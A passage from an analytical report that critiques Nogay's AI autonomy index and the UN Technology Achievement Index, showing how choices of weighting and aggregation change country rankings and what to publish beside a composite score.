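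| Smart grid | Near ANAI | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Finance | Transitional | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Research laboratories | Emerging | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Manufacturing has the highest result, 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Nogay states that the values are illustrative and conceptual, not measured, so this result does not mean that manufacturing is 64% autonomous. The article gives no values for the seven underlying scores or τ. The labels imply that τ is between 0.49 and 0.64, but they don't show how a researcher would find it.

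The formulas also treat compensation oddly. Nogay multiplies the coupling scores because a failure in one should limit the whole, but averages the autonomy scores. A system that made every decision, adapted perfectly and rewrote its own model, but couldn't carry out a single action, would have an AIx of 0.75. An old-fashioned controller that ran a pump for decades without help might score lower because it never modified itself.

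The larger problem for this report is that AIx measures who has the authority to make decisions and doesn't count labour. A factory could score very highly if AI scheduled all production and 2,000 people followed its instructions. A relay that disconnects a faulty power line without human action would score close to zero, because Nogay gives technologies without independent decision logic an AIx of about 0. This isn't a fault in a framework about AI's place in the economy, but it makes the 0.64 almost irrelevant to whether factories need workers.

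Nogay's multiplication of AIx by ICC is still sensible, because it prevents a system from getting a high total when only a small part of it is highly autonomous. A similar formula could be useful if it used measured figures for repairs, deliveries and unattended running time instead of the present scores.

### An index that rewards schools and patents

Established indices of technological readiness have real data, but they measure something else again. The United Nations published the Technology Achievement Index in its Human Development Report of 2001, and the OECD uses it as a teaching example, with a warning that it isn't a model of good practice. It has eight indicators in four groups:

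- creating technology: patents per person, and royalties and licence fees from abroad per person
- spreading recent inventions: internet use, and high- and medium-technology exports as a share of all exports
- spreading old inventions: telephones and electricity
- skills: average years of schooling, and university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering

A country scores well on this index if it has many educated people who invent things and use modern equipment, which may help it automate in the future. But two of the eight indicators measure the population's skills, which would be lost without the people, and none measures how much work machines do alone. Finland ranked first among the 23 countries in the OECD's example, but that is not evidence that its power stations needed fewer workers than those in other countries.

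The index is more useful as a demonstration of how much weights matter. The OECD recalculated it with five weighting methods, keeping the same data. Three of the methods give these ranks:

| | Equal weights | Most favourable weights for each country | Weights from experts' paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 5 | 16 |

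Finland's rank is stable, but Norway's could be fifth or sixteenth. South Korea rises to second place when the experts' weights favour technology exports and university enrolment. Any one of these rankings, read alone, would not show which positions are stable.

### What to publish beside the total

The OECD recommends repeating the calculation with different indicators, scaling methods, weights and aggregation rules, then publishing the range of results. A computer can draw thousands of random sets of weights and record how often each ranking appears.

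If every sector in the hypothetical index of power, chips and mining must have a weight of at least 0.1, the arithmetic mean can range from 0.25 to 0.81 and the geometric mean from 0.15 to 0.71. The minimum sector score is 0.10 whatever the weights. However, the stricter rules, the geometric mean and the minimum, need better data on the weakest sector because they are more sensitive to its score. If mining's true score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the equal-weighted arithmetic mean varies only from 0.57 to 0.63, while the geometric mean varies from 0 to 0.52 and the minimum from 0 to 0.2.

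The publisher should print every sector's score next to the total, state the running time, and mark any estimated values. The headline should name the lowest sector, because readers can't tell from the average which sector to investigate. A fair headline for the example would be "Mining scores lowest, at 0.10. Power scores 0.90 and chips 0.80. The average is 0.60, or 0.25 to 0.81 under other weights."
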